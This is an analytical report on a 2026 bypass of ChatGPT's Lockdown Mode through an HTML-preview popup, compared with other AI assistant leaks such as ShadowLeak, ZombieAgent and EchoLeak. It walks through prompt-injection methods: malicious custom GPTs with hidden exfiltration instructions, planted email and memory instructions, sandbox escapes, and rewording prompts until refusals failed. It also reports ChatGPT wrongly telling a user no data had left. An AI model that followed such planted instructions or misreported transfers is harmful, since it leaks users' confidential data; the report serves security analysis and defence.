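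Brinsa writes in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that the victim saw nothing, but a popup normally appears on the screen. The published accounts don't explain how the researchers hid the popup, so a watchful user might have noticed something. They also don't explain why the user didn't have to open the preview. The Hacker News reports that ChatGPT opened some previews automatically in Goyal's separate flaw, and it may have done the same here.

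The attack was "zero-click" only after the victim opened the malicious GPT. The attacker first had to get her to open it, perhaps with a link in a message or a recommendation on a forum, so the attack was less automatic than one that arrives by email. After she opened it, even a careful user would have had no chance to refuse.

### Why the browser needed a click and the app did not

In a browser, Check Point's popup could not open until the victim clicked inside the preview. Browsers now usually block popups unless the user has just clicked something on the page, because a click suggests that the user wanted a response.

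Requiring a click offers limited protection when an attacker has written the page, because the browser cannot detect what the user expected the click to do. If the preview shows a loan calculator, the user will click on it to use it. An attacker can also get a click much more easily than an approval, since the user isn't asked about outside websites and has no reason to think she is agreeing to anything. Browser users were safer than ChatGPT Classic users, but mainly if they didn't click on the preview.

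ChatGPT Classic opened the popup without any click. Electron leaves it to developers to decide when an app may open a new window. An app has little need for a popup blocker if its developer wrote every page, because the developer can avoid opening unwanted windows. But the HTML preview brought in pages that strangers could influence. The published accounts don't include an explanation, but OpenAI may have allowed unprompted windows for some other feature, or may never have considered blocking them.

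Check Point bypassed the preview's approval script in both settings. The popup blocker was separate from that script and remained in place in the browser, so the attack there needed a click from the victim instead of running silently.

### Fake updates and downloads

The popup in ChatGPT Classic kept the app's icon, and the attacker could choose its title and contents. Check Point used this to imitate a ChatGPT update. The lure is convincing because desktop programs ask people to install updates, and a user who sees such a request in a window with the right icon has little way to tell whether it is real. In a browser, the user could at least check the new page's address.

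The victim had to click a download link to get the fake update, because ChatGPT Classic did not download files by itself. She would normally have had to open the downloaded file as well. Antipov rightly concludes that the malware scenario should not count as an attack that requires no user involvement.

Downloads were easier for the attacker in a browser. According to Brinsa's account of Check Point's findings, nothing blocked the download once the victim had clicked inside the preview and the popup had opened. Both settings required one click, but the desktop user had to click on something that offered her a file, which could have made her suspicious. The browser user could click a button with no apparent connection to a download and then find that a file had arrived.

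For the browser download, the victim probably had to open a link to a shared chat and then click once inside the preview. Brinsa mentions this click, and so does Schock (2026), in *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode soll umgehbar gewesen sein*, who relies on a report by the technology site Notebookcheck. 송 (2026), in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*, writes that the link was enough and that the victim did not need an account. This probably means that the attacker needed only the link to deliver the attack, not that opening it was all the victim had to do.

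Someone who opened a shared chat without an account had no saved conversations for the attacker to steal, so the main danger was the file. Schock advises opening shared chats from unknown sources in a private browser window, without signing in. This helps protect an account, but it would not have stopped the download.

### The forced sign-out

Check Point also found that it could sign the user out by making the main window of ChatGPT Classic load a different page. Making a window load a new page requires less access than reading its contents, so this doesn't mean that the popup could read the main window. The researchers also didn't need the user's login data to end the session.

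A sign-out is a nuisance in itself, but it also gives the user a reason to enter her password. People are used to occasionally having to log in again, so if the next page she saw was the attacker's imitation of OpenAI's login page, she could enter her password there without suspecting anything.

Accounts differ on how much of this Check Point demonstrated. Duggan says the researchers could sign the user out and then present a login page controlled by the attacker. iGuRu's Greek text of Check Point's announcement lists the forced sign-out among the things the researchers presented, but describes the false login page only as something the sign-out could lead to. 송 and Antipov also treat the sign-out as shown and the theft of the password as a consequence. The sign-out is well supported, but it's uncertain whether the video included the false page, which would not have been hard to add.

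In the fourth and most general scenario, the attacker controls a window that looks like part of ChatGPT and can use it to ask for almost anything, such as card details for a subscription that has supposedly expired. Check Point's demonstrations showed that the window could appear and what it could look like, but they could not measure how often victims would comply.

### How much of the chat history?

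Reports disagree about how much data an attacker could have taken. TechRadar's headline refers to access to the "entire chat history", but its article mentions only sensitive data and does not explain the larger claim. Duggan, who read Check Point's report in full, also writes that the GPT could send "the whole chat history", and Schock repeats this from Notebookcheck. Brinsa and iGuRu mention only chat messages. 송 makes the broadest claim, that an attacker could take the whole conversation and uploaded files, and attributes it to the news site Cybersecurity News.

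The disagreement may be partly about what "chat history" means. It can mean everything a user and ChatGPT have written so far in one conversation, or every conversation saved in the account, which for someone who has used ChatGPT daily for two years could include her health, her finances and most of her work. Antipov's report is similarly ambiguous. He first says that the researchers sent out an entire correspondence, then describes a GPT that sent messages from the conversation.

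"The whole chat history" most likely meant the whole of one conversation. The popup could send what the model had copied into the preview page from the conversation in progress, but it could not read ChatGPT's stored data, so it had no obvious way to open the user's other chats. No published account describes how the malicious GPT would have obtained them. This reading is an inference from how the flaw worked, and the question remains unsettled without a clearer statement from Check Point.

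A conversation can contain more than the user typed. If the model reads an uploaded contract, it could copy passages into a preview page as easily as it could copy a chat message. It could do the same with an email that a connected app has retrieved or a detail that ChatGPT has carried over from an earlier chat. The claim about uploaded files is therefore plausible if it means text the model had read. Sending the original file, including any parts the model had not read, would have required something more, which the reports don't describe. The Hacker News lists "data" alongside chat messages among the things an attacker could take, but that doesn't establish whether original files were included.

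An attacker could have reached the other conversations through the false login page, but the victim would have had to type her password into it. If no further check stopped the login, the attacker could then have signed in and read every chat saved in the account, which would have made the broad meaning of "entire chat history" accurate.

Users without Lockdown Mode were also exposed to the vulnerability in the preview, because the popup avoided the approval dialogs that applied to everyone who used the preview. These users also had open all the other outbound routes that Lockdown Mode would have closed.

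### Windows or Mac?

Check Point's zero-click demonstration applies to one desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, which the researchers most likely tested on Windows. Reports call it an Electron app, meaning that it packages web code as a desktop program. That description fits OpenAI's earlier Windows app but not its earlier Mac app, which OpenAI wrote with Apple's own tools. Duggan, who read the full report, doesn't name the operating system, and neither do The Hacker News, Brinsa or iGuRu.

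Mac users may still have been vulnerable if the test was on Windows. A native app can also display web pages, using the operating system's browser engine. OpenAI's configuration of that engine would determine whether the popup opened in the Mac app and whether it needed a click. The method of escaping the preview's sandbox also worked outside Electron, but this does not establish that the popup would have opened on its own in other apps.

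The published accounts also don't report a test of OpenAI's newer desktop app, from July 2026. People who had moved to it before September may have been exposed to the zero-click attack, the version that needed a click, or neither.

### A lawyer with Lockdown Mode on

Suppose that in August 2026 a lawyer is preparing to settle a dispute between her client, a small manufacturer, and a former supplier. She uses ChatGPT Classic on a Windows computer and has turned on Lockdown Mode, accepting the loss of some features to protect confidential material. She is close to the kind of user OpenAI had in mind.

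She finds a custom GPT for drafting settlement letters on a forum for lawyers. An attacker made it and gave it instructions she can't see, to write good letters and also to pass on what users type. It has a sensible name and a page on ChatGPT's website.

She explains that the supplier is asking for €400,000, and that her client would pay up to €250,000 but wants to start at €120,000. She adds that the client's best witness has moved abroad and may refuse to testify. She then uploads a draft of the agreement and asks for a firm opening letter.

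The GPT writes a good letter. The model also writes text from her messages into a page for the HTML preview. Code in the page opens a window through the route Check Point found, and the request for that window sends the text to the attacker's server. ChatGPT does not ask her to approve anything. If her experience matches that of the victim Brinsa describes, she sees only a helpful reply. Lockdown Mode is on throughout, and its restrictions on browsing and images are working as OpenAI intended.

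The attacker now knows the highest sum her client would pay and the weakest part of the case. If the supplier gets that information, it can refuse every offer below €250,000. Changing her password or deleting the conversation would not help, because the attacker already has a copy. She might never connect a disappointing settlement with the letter-writing GPT. If she does find out, she may have to tell her client that she disclosed confidential information.

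The attacker probably does not have her conversations about other clients. Those would be at risk if details from them had entered this conversation, or if the attacker signed her out and she typed her password into a fake login page. The fake page would be her first real chance to notice the attack, and she might well miss it because it would appear in an app she trusts.

In a browser, the same GPT would have had to get her to click inside the preview. A lawyer who wanted only a letter might have had no reason to click, but she probably would have if the GPT had offered her a small calculator to compare a lump sum with payments over three years. A new tab or window might then have opened, but by the time she could close it, the request with her client's figures would already have gone out.

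## How was the flaw fixed, and was it ever used?

OpenAI fixed the flaw before it became public. Check Point had reported it privately, as researchers usually do to give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. On 18 September 2026, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the two popup permissions. Check Point tried its method again, found that it no longer worked, and published its research on 5 November.

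| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | OpenAI announces Lockdown Mode for organisations | OpenAI |
| 19 February | OpenAI launches the HTML preview | OpenAI |
| 4 June | OpenAI begins extending Lockdown Mode to personal accounts | OpenAI |
| Not public | Check Point reports the flaw to OpenAI | Nobody |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells Check Point about the repair | Check Point |
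| Not public | Check Point repeats its test | Nobody |
| 5 November | Check Point publishes | Check Point |

The most important missing detail is the date of Check Point's private report to OpenAI. Without it, outsiders can't tell how quickly OpenAI acted, or how long it kept offering Lockdown Mode after learning of the bypass. OpenAI was quick if the report came in early September, but it left a serious flaw open for months if the report came in spring.

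Researchers often publish the date they reported a flaw. The security company Tenable's notice about an earlier ChatGPT flaw, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, includes a timeline that starts with the report to OpenAI on 15 April 2025. Another flaw from 2025, ShadowLeak, let attackers take Gmail data through Deep Research. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Patches 'ShadowLeak' Flaw That Let ChatGPT's Deep Research Exfiltrate Gmail Data*, the security company Radware reported it on 18 June and OpenAI had a fix in place in early August, six or seven weeks later.

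The date of the fix is also slightly uncertain. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI addressed the flaw on 18 September, but Antipov and Duggan say that was the day OpenAI told Check Point about the fix, so OpenAI may have made the change a little earlier.

### How long could the flaw have been open?

Nobody can have been exposed to the flaw for more than 211 days, the time between the launch of the HTML preview and the repair on 18 September. Organisations could already use Lockdown Mode when OpenAI launched the preview, so a company that adopted the mode early may have relied on it for the whole period. Personal accounts had the mode for at most 106 days before the repair, because it began rolling out to them on 4 June, and some people will have received it later.

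Both figures are upper bounds because the date when OpenAI gave the preview its faulty permissions isn't public. Duggan points out that Check Point doesn't give it. OpenAI may have set the permissions on the first day, or added them later to make links work better. If it added them in August, the flaw was open for a few weeks. OpenAI could presumably find the date in its code history.

It is also uncertain when the zero-click version became possible. It depended on ChatGPT Classic letting a page open a window without a click, and no published account dates this behaviour.

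The flaw may have harmed few people despite the long exposure, because users were at risk only if they encountered malicious content, for example by opening an attacker's custom GPT. Duggan adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people had Lockdown Mode on.

### Is there any sign of real attacks?

No published account describes a real attack that used the flaw. Antipov writes that the researchers did not report any, and Duggan has no evidence of any. Attacks could still have happened without Check Point knowing, because it could not see other people's conversations.

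OpenAI is best placed to know whether anyone used the flaw. The model writes the code for a preview as part of its reply, so a saved conversation may still contain the code that opened the popup. OpenAI also holds the instructions of every custom GPT. It could search both for signs of the method, although it would probably miss conversations that users had deleted. The theft would be harder to see, because the method sent the text straight from the user's device to the attacker's server.

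OpenAI's Lockdown Mode help page lists monitoring, and audit logs for enterprise customers, among the protections that the mode builds on. But there is no published report that OpenAI searched its records for uses of this flaw.

Employers that record their employees' connections may also have evidence, because the popup's request left from the user's own computer. In the ShadowLeak attack, the data left from OpenAI's cloud, where, as Particle.news notes, a victim's usual defences could not detect the transfer. In a browser, the popup's request would look like a visit to an unfamiliar website, but in ChatGPT Classic it might stand out more if the company also records which program made each connection.

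A company searching its records would not know which address to look for, because Check Point, according to Duggan, published no attackers' domains or addresses. That is unsurprising if the only known use was a demonstration. The records may also be gone. On 5 November, a company that keeps them for 90 days could look back only to 7 August, which covers the last 42 days before the repair. If OpenAI had announced the flaw on 18 September, the company could have looked back to 20 June.

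The fix already covered all ChatGPT users when the flaw was published, so publication gave attackers nothing they could use against them. Publishing a flaw in installed software often helps attackers, because some people have not yet updated. To exploit this flaw, an attacker would have had to find it independently before 18 September. That is quite possible, because the method relied on ordinary features of the web, and Check Point was not the only one looking at the preview, where Goyal found a different flaw.

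The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against widespread use of the flaw, because a large campaign would probably have attracted attention, perhaps through complaints about a particular GPT. It is very little evidence against targeted use, because a theft from a few carefully chosen people could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had designed Lockdown Mode for people who might be targeted this way.

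### Why users had nothing to install

ChatGPT runs mostly on OpenAI's servers. TechRadar reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw there, and Schock writes that users did not have to install anything or change a setting.

OpenAI could protect all its users with a single change. A flaw in installed software takes longer to disappear because, after the developer releases an update, every user or IT department has to install it. Some do so within hours, but others never do.

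This apparently included people using ChatGPT Classic, although that is an installed program. The app probably loads the preview from OpenAI's servers, so it received the corrected permissions without an update. The accounts do not establish whether OpenAI also changed the app's ability to open windows without a click. With the permissions gone, the preview can no longer exploit this behavior. It could matter again if someone found another way out of the sandbox, so Duggan's advice to keep the app up to date is still sensible.

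Users of a hosted service depend on the provider's word. A company can compare the installed version of a program with the developer's notice, but ChatGPT users have no version number to check for the preview. Since the preview runs on the user's device, a specialist could inspect its current permissions, but that would not show when OpenAI changed them, and OpenAI could change them again without telling anyone.

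A flaw in a hosted service is also hard to study after it is repaired, because researchers can't keep an old copy to attack, as they can with an installed program. The vulnerable preview had been gone for 48 days when Check Point published, so outsiders could not repeat the original test and could confirm only that the method had stopped working.

Delaying publication makes more sense for installed software, where it gives people time to update. ChatGPT users did not need that time. The researchers may have needed some of the 48 days for the retest and for writing up their work, but no account explains the full delay. Until publication, anyone who had given confidential material to a suspicious GPT over the summer had no reason to look into it.

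#### No CVE number

Security staff usually track flaws by their CVE numbers. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each flaw it lists a unique number. An administrator can use the number to find which of the organisation's computers need an update.

This flaw does not appear to have a CVE number. Duggan looked for one and found none, and he writes that Check Point does not cite one. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*, an IT company's summary of The Hacker News's article, also notes that the article does not mention a CVE.

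That is common for hosted services, and it does not mean that the flaw was minor. The number loses its main practical use if customers have nothing to update, but it would still have been a helpful label here. Check Point and Goyal disclosed different flaws in the same preview about a week apart. Check Point Research's publication list, *AI Research*, also includes a third ChatGPT flaw, published on 8 September, that allowed data to leak between accounts. A reader who sees a brief mention of "the ChatGPT sandbox flaw" may have trouble telling which one it means.

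### How reliable are the accounts?

Nearly everything public about the flaw comes from Check Point. Journalists and bloggers have written about it in at least six languages, mostly repeating the same research. Duggan read Check Point's full report, and Brinsa lists the report and a Check Point blog post among the sources for *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*. The Hacker News quotes Check Point's Smadja. The Greek text on iGuRu reads like a press release. 송 relies partly on other news sites, and Schock, who used a report by Notebookcheck, warns readers that the account comes from a single source and has not been independently confirmed.

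Details can change when articles draw on one another. For example, TechRadar writes that OpenAI had to upgrade Lockdown Mode, but the fix Duggan describes changed the HTML preview.

OpenAI's own account of the repair is almost entirely missing. The Hacker News and TechRadar carry no comment from the company, and the public learned of the repair from Check Point. OpenAI's *Security* news page had no post about it in September. Software companies fix many reported flaws without announcing each one, so this is not suspicious in itself. But OpenAI does sometimes discuss security problems on that page, as it did in August with a post about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

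OpenAI's account of the separate ChatGPT flaw that Check Point published in March also came second-hand. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that, according to Check Point, OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and had fully deployed a fix by 20 February. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI knew about the popup flaw before Check Point told it.

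Check Point has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products, including protection for AI systems. In *When AI Trust Breaks*, its blog post about the March flaw, it told companies that AI "requires an independent security layer on top". A report that OpenAI's own protection failed helps sell that layer. This is a reason to be careful with what Check Point emphasizes, such as the zero-click theft, and with its advice to companies.

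It is a weaker reason to doubt that the flaw existed. Check Point would take a considerable risk by inventing a flaw that OpenAI could publicly deny, and there is no sign that OpenAI has disputed the account. The explanation is specific and matches the published rules on how browsers treat popups from a sandboxed frame. The reported fix is what one would expect if the explanation were correct. Alexey Bukhteyev, who found the flaw, was also the researcher behind the ChatGPT flaw published on 8 September, so he evidently knew the product well.

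No one has published an independent test of the original flaw. Duggan did not try the method or verify the repair, and he says of his own article that "five percent of this is wrong somewhere."

Check Point's claims are not equally well supported. The sandbox escape is the best supported, because anyone who knows the web standards can follow the reasoning. The silent theft in ChatGPT Classic is less well supported, because it also depended on how OpenAI had configured the app, and the evidence for that is Check Point's demonstration. The evidence that the fix worked is Check Point's retest. Check Point had little to gain from declaring the problem solved if it wasn't, but retesting one method can't rule out other ways around the preview's restrictions.

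## How does it compare with other leaks from AI assistants?

On 18 October 2026, thirty days after OpenAI told Check Point about the repair, researchers at the security firm Parameter reported a second, more serious way around the HTML preview's restrictions. Goyal (2026) showed in *Do the Math* that a shared chat could run an attacker's code inside the ChatGPT session of a signed-in user who opened it.

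### The account takeover in the same preview

The attacker's code had the same access as the ChatGPT website. In a test between separate accounts, it listed the victim's conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared, and sent part of that conversation to the researchers' server. According to Goyal, the code could also have read files and made changes to the account.

In the most reliable version of the attack, the victim opened the link and clicked the Preview button once. In a later version, ChatGPT opened the preview by itself, so following the link was enough. The researchers reproduced the automatic version three times in a separate account. The code relied on the victim's signed-in session, so opening the link in a private browser window without signing in would have protected her account.

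The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) explains that the preview's sandbox worked, but the main ChatGPT page had a weakness. The page had loaded a maths component to draw a graph, and this component accepted messages from other frames without checking where they came from. The messages could contain web code, so code in the preview could inject more code into the main page, where the sandbox did not apply.

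OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised its severity rating to the highest category and had a fix in place by 26 October, eight days after the report. The fix made ChatGPT's website reject the messages that the attack relied on. Parameter reported no use of the flaw by real attackers. OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought "a bit cheap" for a flaw this serious.

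Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different, and the details and dates support this. Check Point's popup could send text out of a conversation but could not act as the user. Goyal's code could make requests to ChatGPT as the victim, so it could reach every saved conversation. His attack did not need a popup, so it still worked in October, after OpenAI had removed the preview's popup permissions.

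OpenAI's September repair was therefore sound but narrow. After Check Point's report, OpenAI either did not check what else the preview could reach, or checked and missed the maths component.

### Code that was supposed to have no connection

Apart from the preview, ChatGPT also runs code in an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI designed this environment to have no direct internet access, but in March 2026 Check Point Research showed that data could still leave it. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections, but the environment could still look up website addresses, and data could be sent out in those lookups.

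An attacker could have taken the user's messages, text from uploaded files, and the model's conclusions. The conclusions may be the most valuable, since a thief who wants to know what a long contract commits someone to would rather have a summary than the full text. The victim had to paste in a malicious prompt or open a malicious custom GPT and chat with it.

For one demonstration, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, then described some symptoms and asked for help. The researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point, the model operated as if the environment could not send data out, so it did not recognise the transfer.

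ChatGPT normally shows an approval dialog listing the destination and the data before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service. The address lookups did not trigger that dialog. The researchers could also use the same channel to run commands inside the environment, where the safety checks on the model's replies did not apply.

OpenAI's fix was in place more than five weeks before Check Point published its report, which does not describe the fix. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that there was no evidence of malicious use.

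Check Point research published on 8 September 2026 examined the same environment, and OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) summarises the findings. OpenAI gave each account its own isolated environment, but the environments could communicate through a shared internal service that supplies software packages. An attacker with another account could run hidden tasks in the victim's session, using the victim's connected tools, with no sign of it in the visible conversation. Emails and conversation history were among the data at risk.

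### Instructions in web pages and emails

The best-known leaks of 2025 began with content that ChatGPT read for the user. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and techniques that put users' memories and chat history at risk. Several were of little use alone but became dangerous when combined.

OpenAI had expected web pages to contain planted instructions, so it had a separate model read them. This model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, had no access to the user's memories or conversation. Tenable found that SearchGPT would follow instructions in the comments under a blog post, though it had no private data for an attacker to steal. But SearchGPT's answer became part of the user's conversation with ChatGPT, which did have the private data and followed instructions contained in that answer.

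The data then left through images in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI also had a safeguard against this, which checked the links that ChatGPT displays. But it always allowed links to Bing, and the links in Bing's search results redirect to other websites.

Depending on the scenario, the victim had to ask for a summary of a blog post and send a follow-up message, click a link that submitted a prompt for her, or just ask a question that led ChatGPT to search the web. Tenable also showed that an attacker could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, so that the leak continued in later conversations. When it published its findings, Tenable said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities, but that several still worked in GPT-5, then the newest model.

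#### ShadowLeak and its return

ShadowLeak, the 2025 flaw in Deep Research, put Gmail data at risk when a user connected her mailbox and asked for a report on her recent email. If one of the messages came from an attacker, the agent could follow the instructions in it, find personal details elsewhere in the inbox and send them out.

In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the model rejected the researchers' first, direct requests as malicious. Later versions worked some of the time, and the researchers kept rewording them until the attack succeeded in every repeated test. The safeguards were not deterministic, so an attacker could keep trying.

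The tool also failed when Deep Research opened the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. Radware observed no limit on which addresses it could open, although OpenAI did restrict the destinations of links and images in ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling Radware, and did not acknowledge the flaw until 3 September 2025. Its new rule stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address that someone else had supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researchers then leaked data without altering any address. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* says this took only "modest effort".

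ZombieAgent put more at risk than ShadowLeak had. It could take data from Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub as well as Gmail, and from the user's chat history and memories. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with her email, or share a malicious file with it. An attacker could also use a malicious file to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had tried to stop ChatGPT from using memory and connected services in the same chat, but its rule only blocked using them in one order. Radware also demonstrated a version that collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker could send the same malicious email to the victim's contacts.

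Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the fix limited ChatGPT's ability to open links from emails, with some exceptions.

### A case from Microsoft

Other companies' assistants have leaked data in similar ways. EchoLeak, which Aim Security discovered in 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker sent an email, and Copilot later read it and followed its instructions, retrieving data from outside that email and putting it into a request the attacker could observe. Radware adds that the leak happened when Copilot displayed the attacker's content, such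 as an image, on the user's screen.

The attack did not require the victim to click on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it in its subtitle as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" means that the exploit worked on a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and gave it a CVE number, which the November flaw appears to lack. Microsoft rated the repaired flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

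### Which part failed?

Most of these leaks required two failures. The model followed instructions it should have ignored, and another part of the product then let the data out. The table lists these failures separately. A dash means the published accounts do not attribute a failure to that part.

| Leak | Model's handling of instructions | Tool | Code-running environment | Display of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
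| EchoLeak (Copilot, 2025) | Followed a stranger's email | – | – | Displayed content sent data out |
| ShadowLeak (2025) | Followed a stranger's email | Deep Research opened the attacker's address | – | – |
| Tenable's findings (2025) | Followed text on web pages | Link check trusted addresses that redirect | – | Images sent data out |
| ZombieAgent (2025) | Followed a stranger's email or file | Browsing opened the attacker's links; memory stored instructions | – | Images sent data out in a weaker version |
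| Check Point's March 2026 finding | Followed a malicious prompt or custom GPT | – | Address lookups carried data out | – |
| Check Point's September 2026 finding | Probably carried out the hidden tasks | – | Separate accounts could communicate | – |
| Parameter's finding (October 2026) | – | – | – | Main page accepted code from the preview |
| Lockdown Mode bypass (November 2026) | Copied messages into a page for the attacker | – | – | Preview could open an unrestricted popup |

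Parameter's flaw is the exception in the second column. The shared chat already contained the attacker's code, so the attacker did not have to trick the victim's assistant. Even a model immune to prompt injection would not have prevented the takeover.

Such a model would have helped a great deal with the other leaks, but nobody knows how to build one. The repairs researchers have described therefore changed what the software around the model would allow. These repairs take effect quickly and are easy to test, but they usually block only the attack that prompted them. ZombieAgent is the clearest example. OpenAI closed ShadowLeak by forbidding one way of putting data into a web address, and Radware then found another way to do it.

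In most of the ChatGPT cases, OpenAI had also foreseen the danger. It had a link check, a separate model for browsing, a code environment cut off from ordinary connections, and approval dialogs for outside requests. Each safeguard worked on the route it was designed for, but the data left by a different one. In the November case, a popup similarly avoided the preview's approval script.

### Would Lockdown Mode have blocked them?

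All the 2025 leaks came before Lockdown Mode. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that ZombieAgent was published on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI announced the mode five weeks later. The comparison below checks each leak, as the researchers described it, against the restrictions listed on OpenAI's help page in late October 2026. It can show whether a restriction covers the leak's route, but not whether it would have stopped the leak.

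Lockdown Mode would clearly have stopped ShadowLeak, because it turns off Deep Research, the tool that attack depended on. It also limits browsing to stored pages, so a request to the attacker's server would not have gone out even if Deep Research had been available.

Lockdown Mode's restriction on browsing also covers the main version of ZombieAgent, in which ChatGPT opened the attacker's links from OpenAI's servers. But OpenAI says the mode does not change memory, so an instruction an attacker had planted there would have stayed, and could have taken effect in any chat where the user turned the mode off.

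Whether Lockdown Mode would have stopped the attacks Tenable found depends on the scenario. The thefts of private data relied on images in replies, which OpenAI says ChatGPT "may not" display in Lockdown Mode. That is weaker than its statement that Deep Research "is disabled". Tenable's phishing scenario ended with the user clicking a link, and the published restrictions don't mention ordinary links in replies.

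It is less clear whether Lockdown Mode would have stopped the leak that Check Point reported in March. The help page has no entry for address lookups from the code-running environment. It says that ChatGPT can still work on files that users upload, which suggests that the environment stays in use. In the doctor demonstration, the user had uploaded the file. Unless OpenAI had an unpublished restriction, the leak would probably have worked in Lockdown Mode. This may have been possible in practice, because OpenAI announced the mode on 13 February and did not finish deploying the fix until 20 February.

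In the September finding, the channel between accounts ran through a service inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI promises that browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside that network. It could have kept that promise while one customer's data reached another customer, and the published restrictions do not cover this case.

They also do not cover Parameter's flaw. Lockdown Mode does not restrict conversation sharing, and the help page has no entry for the HTML preview. The image restriction applies to what ChatGPT shows in its replies or fetches from the web, whereas the attacker's code made its own requests from the victim's browser. If the code could do whatever the signed-in user could, it might also have been able to turn off Lockdown Mode in her settings, though this is an inference from Goyal's account. It is unclear from the documents whether the attack would have worked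 with the mode on.

Lockdown Mode is a setting in OpenAI's products, so it hardly applies to EchoLeak, but a similar rule against displaying images from the web would have addressed the route Radware describes.

The published restrictions thus match the ChatGPT leaks of 2025 fairly well but do not list the routes used in 2026. OpenAI may have designed the mode around the leaks it knew about, which would have been a reasonable place to start, though it has not said so. The mismatch also arises partly because researchers look for weaknesses that existing defences miss. They rarely report attacks that the defences stop, so Lockdown Mode may have prevented thefts that nobody has heard of.

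### What was different about the November case

The Lockdown Mode bypass put less data at risk than some of the other flaws. It most likely exposed only the messages in one conversation, unless the victim also gave away her password. Parameter's flaw exposed a whole account, and ZombieAgent could reach mailboxes and company documents and then spread to other people.

The bypass also wasn't the first to defeat a defence against data theft. Tenable had got past OpenAI's link check, and Radware had got past the fix for ShadowLeak. But those defences ran in the background for everyone, and most users did not know they existed and lost little or nothing because of them. Lockdown Mode was optional, and people who turned it on gave up useful features for stricter protection because they had decided that ChatGPT's normal defences were not enough for their work.

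ShadowLeak could also have affected anyone who had connected a mailbox and received a malicious email, while an attack on Lockdown Mode users would have targeted people who had chosen the mode because they had sensitive data.

Check Point's flaw is called a Lockdown Mode bypass partly because the researchers examined it with that mode in mind. The March leak and Parameter's takeover might also count as bypasses, since OpenAI's published restrictions give no clear reason to think that Lockdown Mode would have stopped either. Check Point, however, demonstrated its flaw with the mode switched on.

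## What would make a setting like Lockdown Mode dependable?

Headlines overstate the disagreement between Check Point and OpenAI about the bypass. Check Point's Smadja told The Hacker News that AI security controls are only as strong as the application around them. According to Duggan, Check Point's report concludes that guardrails help but offer no absolute guarantee. OpenAI had already presented Lockdown Mode as a way to reduce risk, without a guarantee. Willison had welcomed the mode in June because it blocks the route by which data could leave, and had inferred that ChatGPT without it lacks robust protection. The bypass contradicts neither view, but it meant that people who had turned the mode on also lacked robust protection for a time.

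In *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, Brinsa approves of OpenAI's offer of fewer features in exchange for greater safety, and he credits the company with stating that tradeoff plainly. But he argues that a business that accepts a worse product to protect sensitive work is entitled to protection everywhere its data can go.

OpenAI's disclaimers cover part of this. A user who has read that new techniques may still get data out has accepted some risk from attacks nobody has thought of yet. But OpenAI launched the HTML preview, and only OpenAI could have checked it against the mode before release. Brinsa's standard is reasonable for features that OpenAI adds to its own product. It is unreasonable if it means promising that nobody will ever find another way to get data out, because no software company could keep that promise.

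### Does the bypass discredit the approach?

Lockdown Mode is based on the principle that software should block outbound data whatever the model does. OpenAI failed to apply that principle to one route, the popup, which had no effective block, so Check Point's demonstration did not test the principle itself.

An experiment in *Silent Egress* (2026) gives a better idea of how useful the principle is. The researchers had an AI agent read a web page with planted instructions to send private data to an outside server. They tried several defences, with 30 runs for each. Without any defence, the data went out every time. When the researchers told the model never to follow instructions from web content, it still sent the data in two thirds of the runs. Marking the web content as untrusted made no difference by itself, and more than half of the attacks still worked when the two measures were combined.

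An allow-list, which let the agent contact only approved websites, stopped all 30 attempts to steal the data, even though the attacker fooled the model into trying to send it each time.

The experiment used one small model, and the researchers deliberately made the attack easy. A stronger model might have resisted more often. The attacker's site was also clearly outside the approved list, and the researchers did not test less obvious channels such as address lookups, which carried the data out in Check Point's March finding. The result supports blocking a known route with a fixed rule, but it doesn't show that a developer will find every route.

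The more serious objection to Lockdown Mode is that if every leak counts as a mistake in execution, no leak could count against the principle behind it. That principle works only when every route is closed, so it may be of little practical use if ChatGPT gains features faster than OpenAI can check them.

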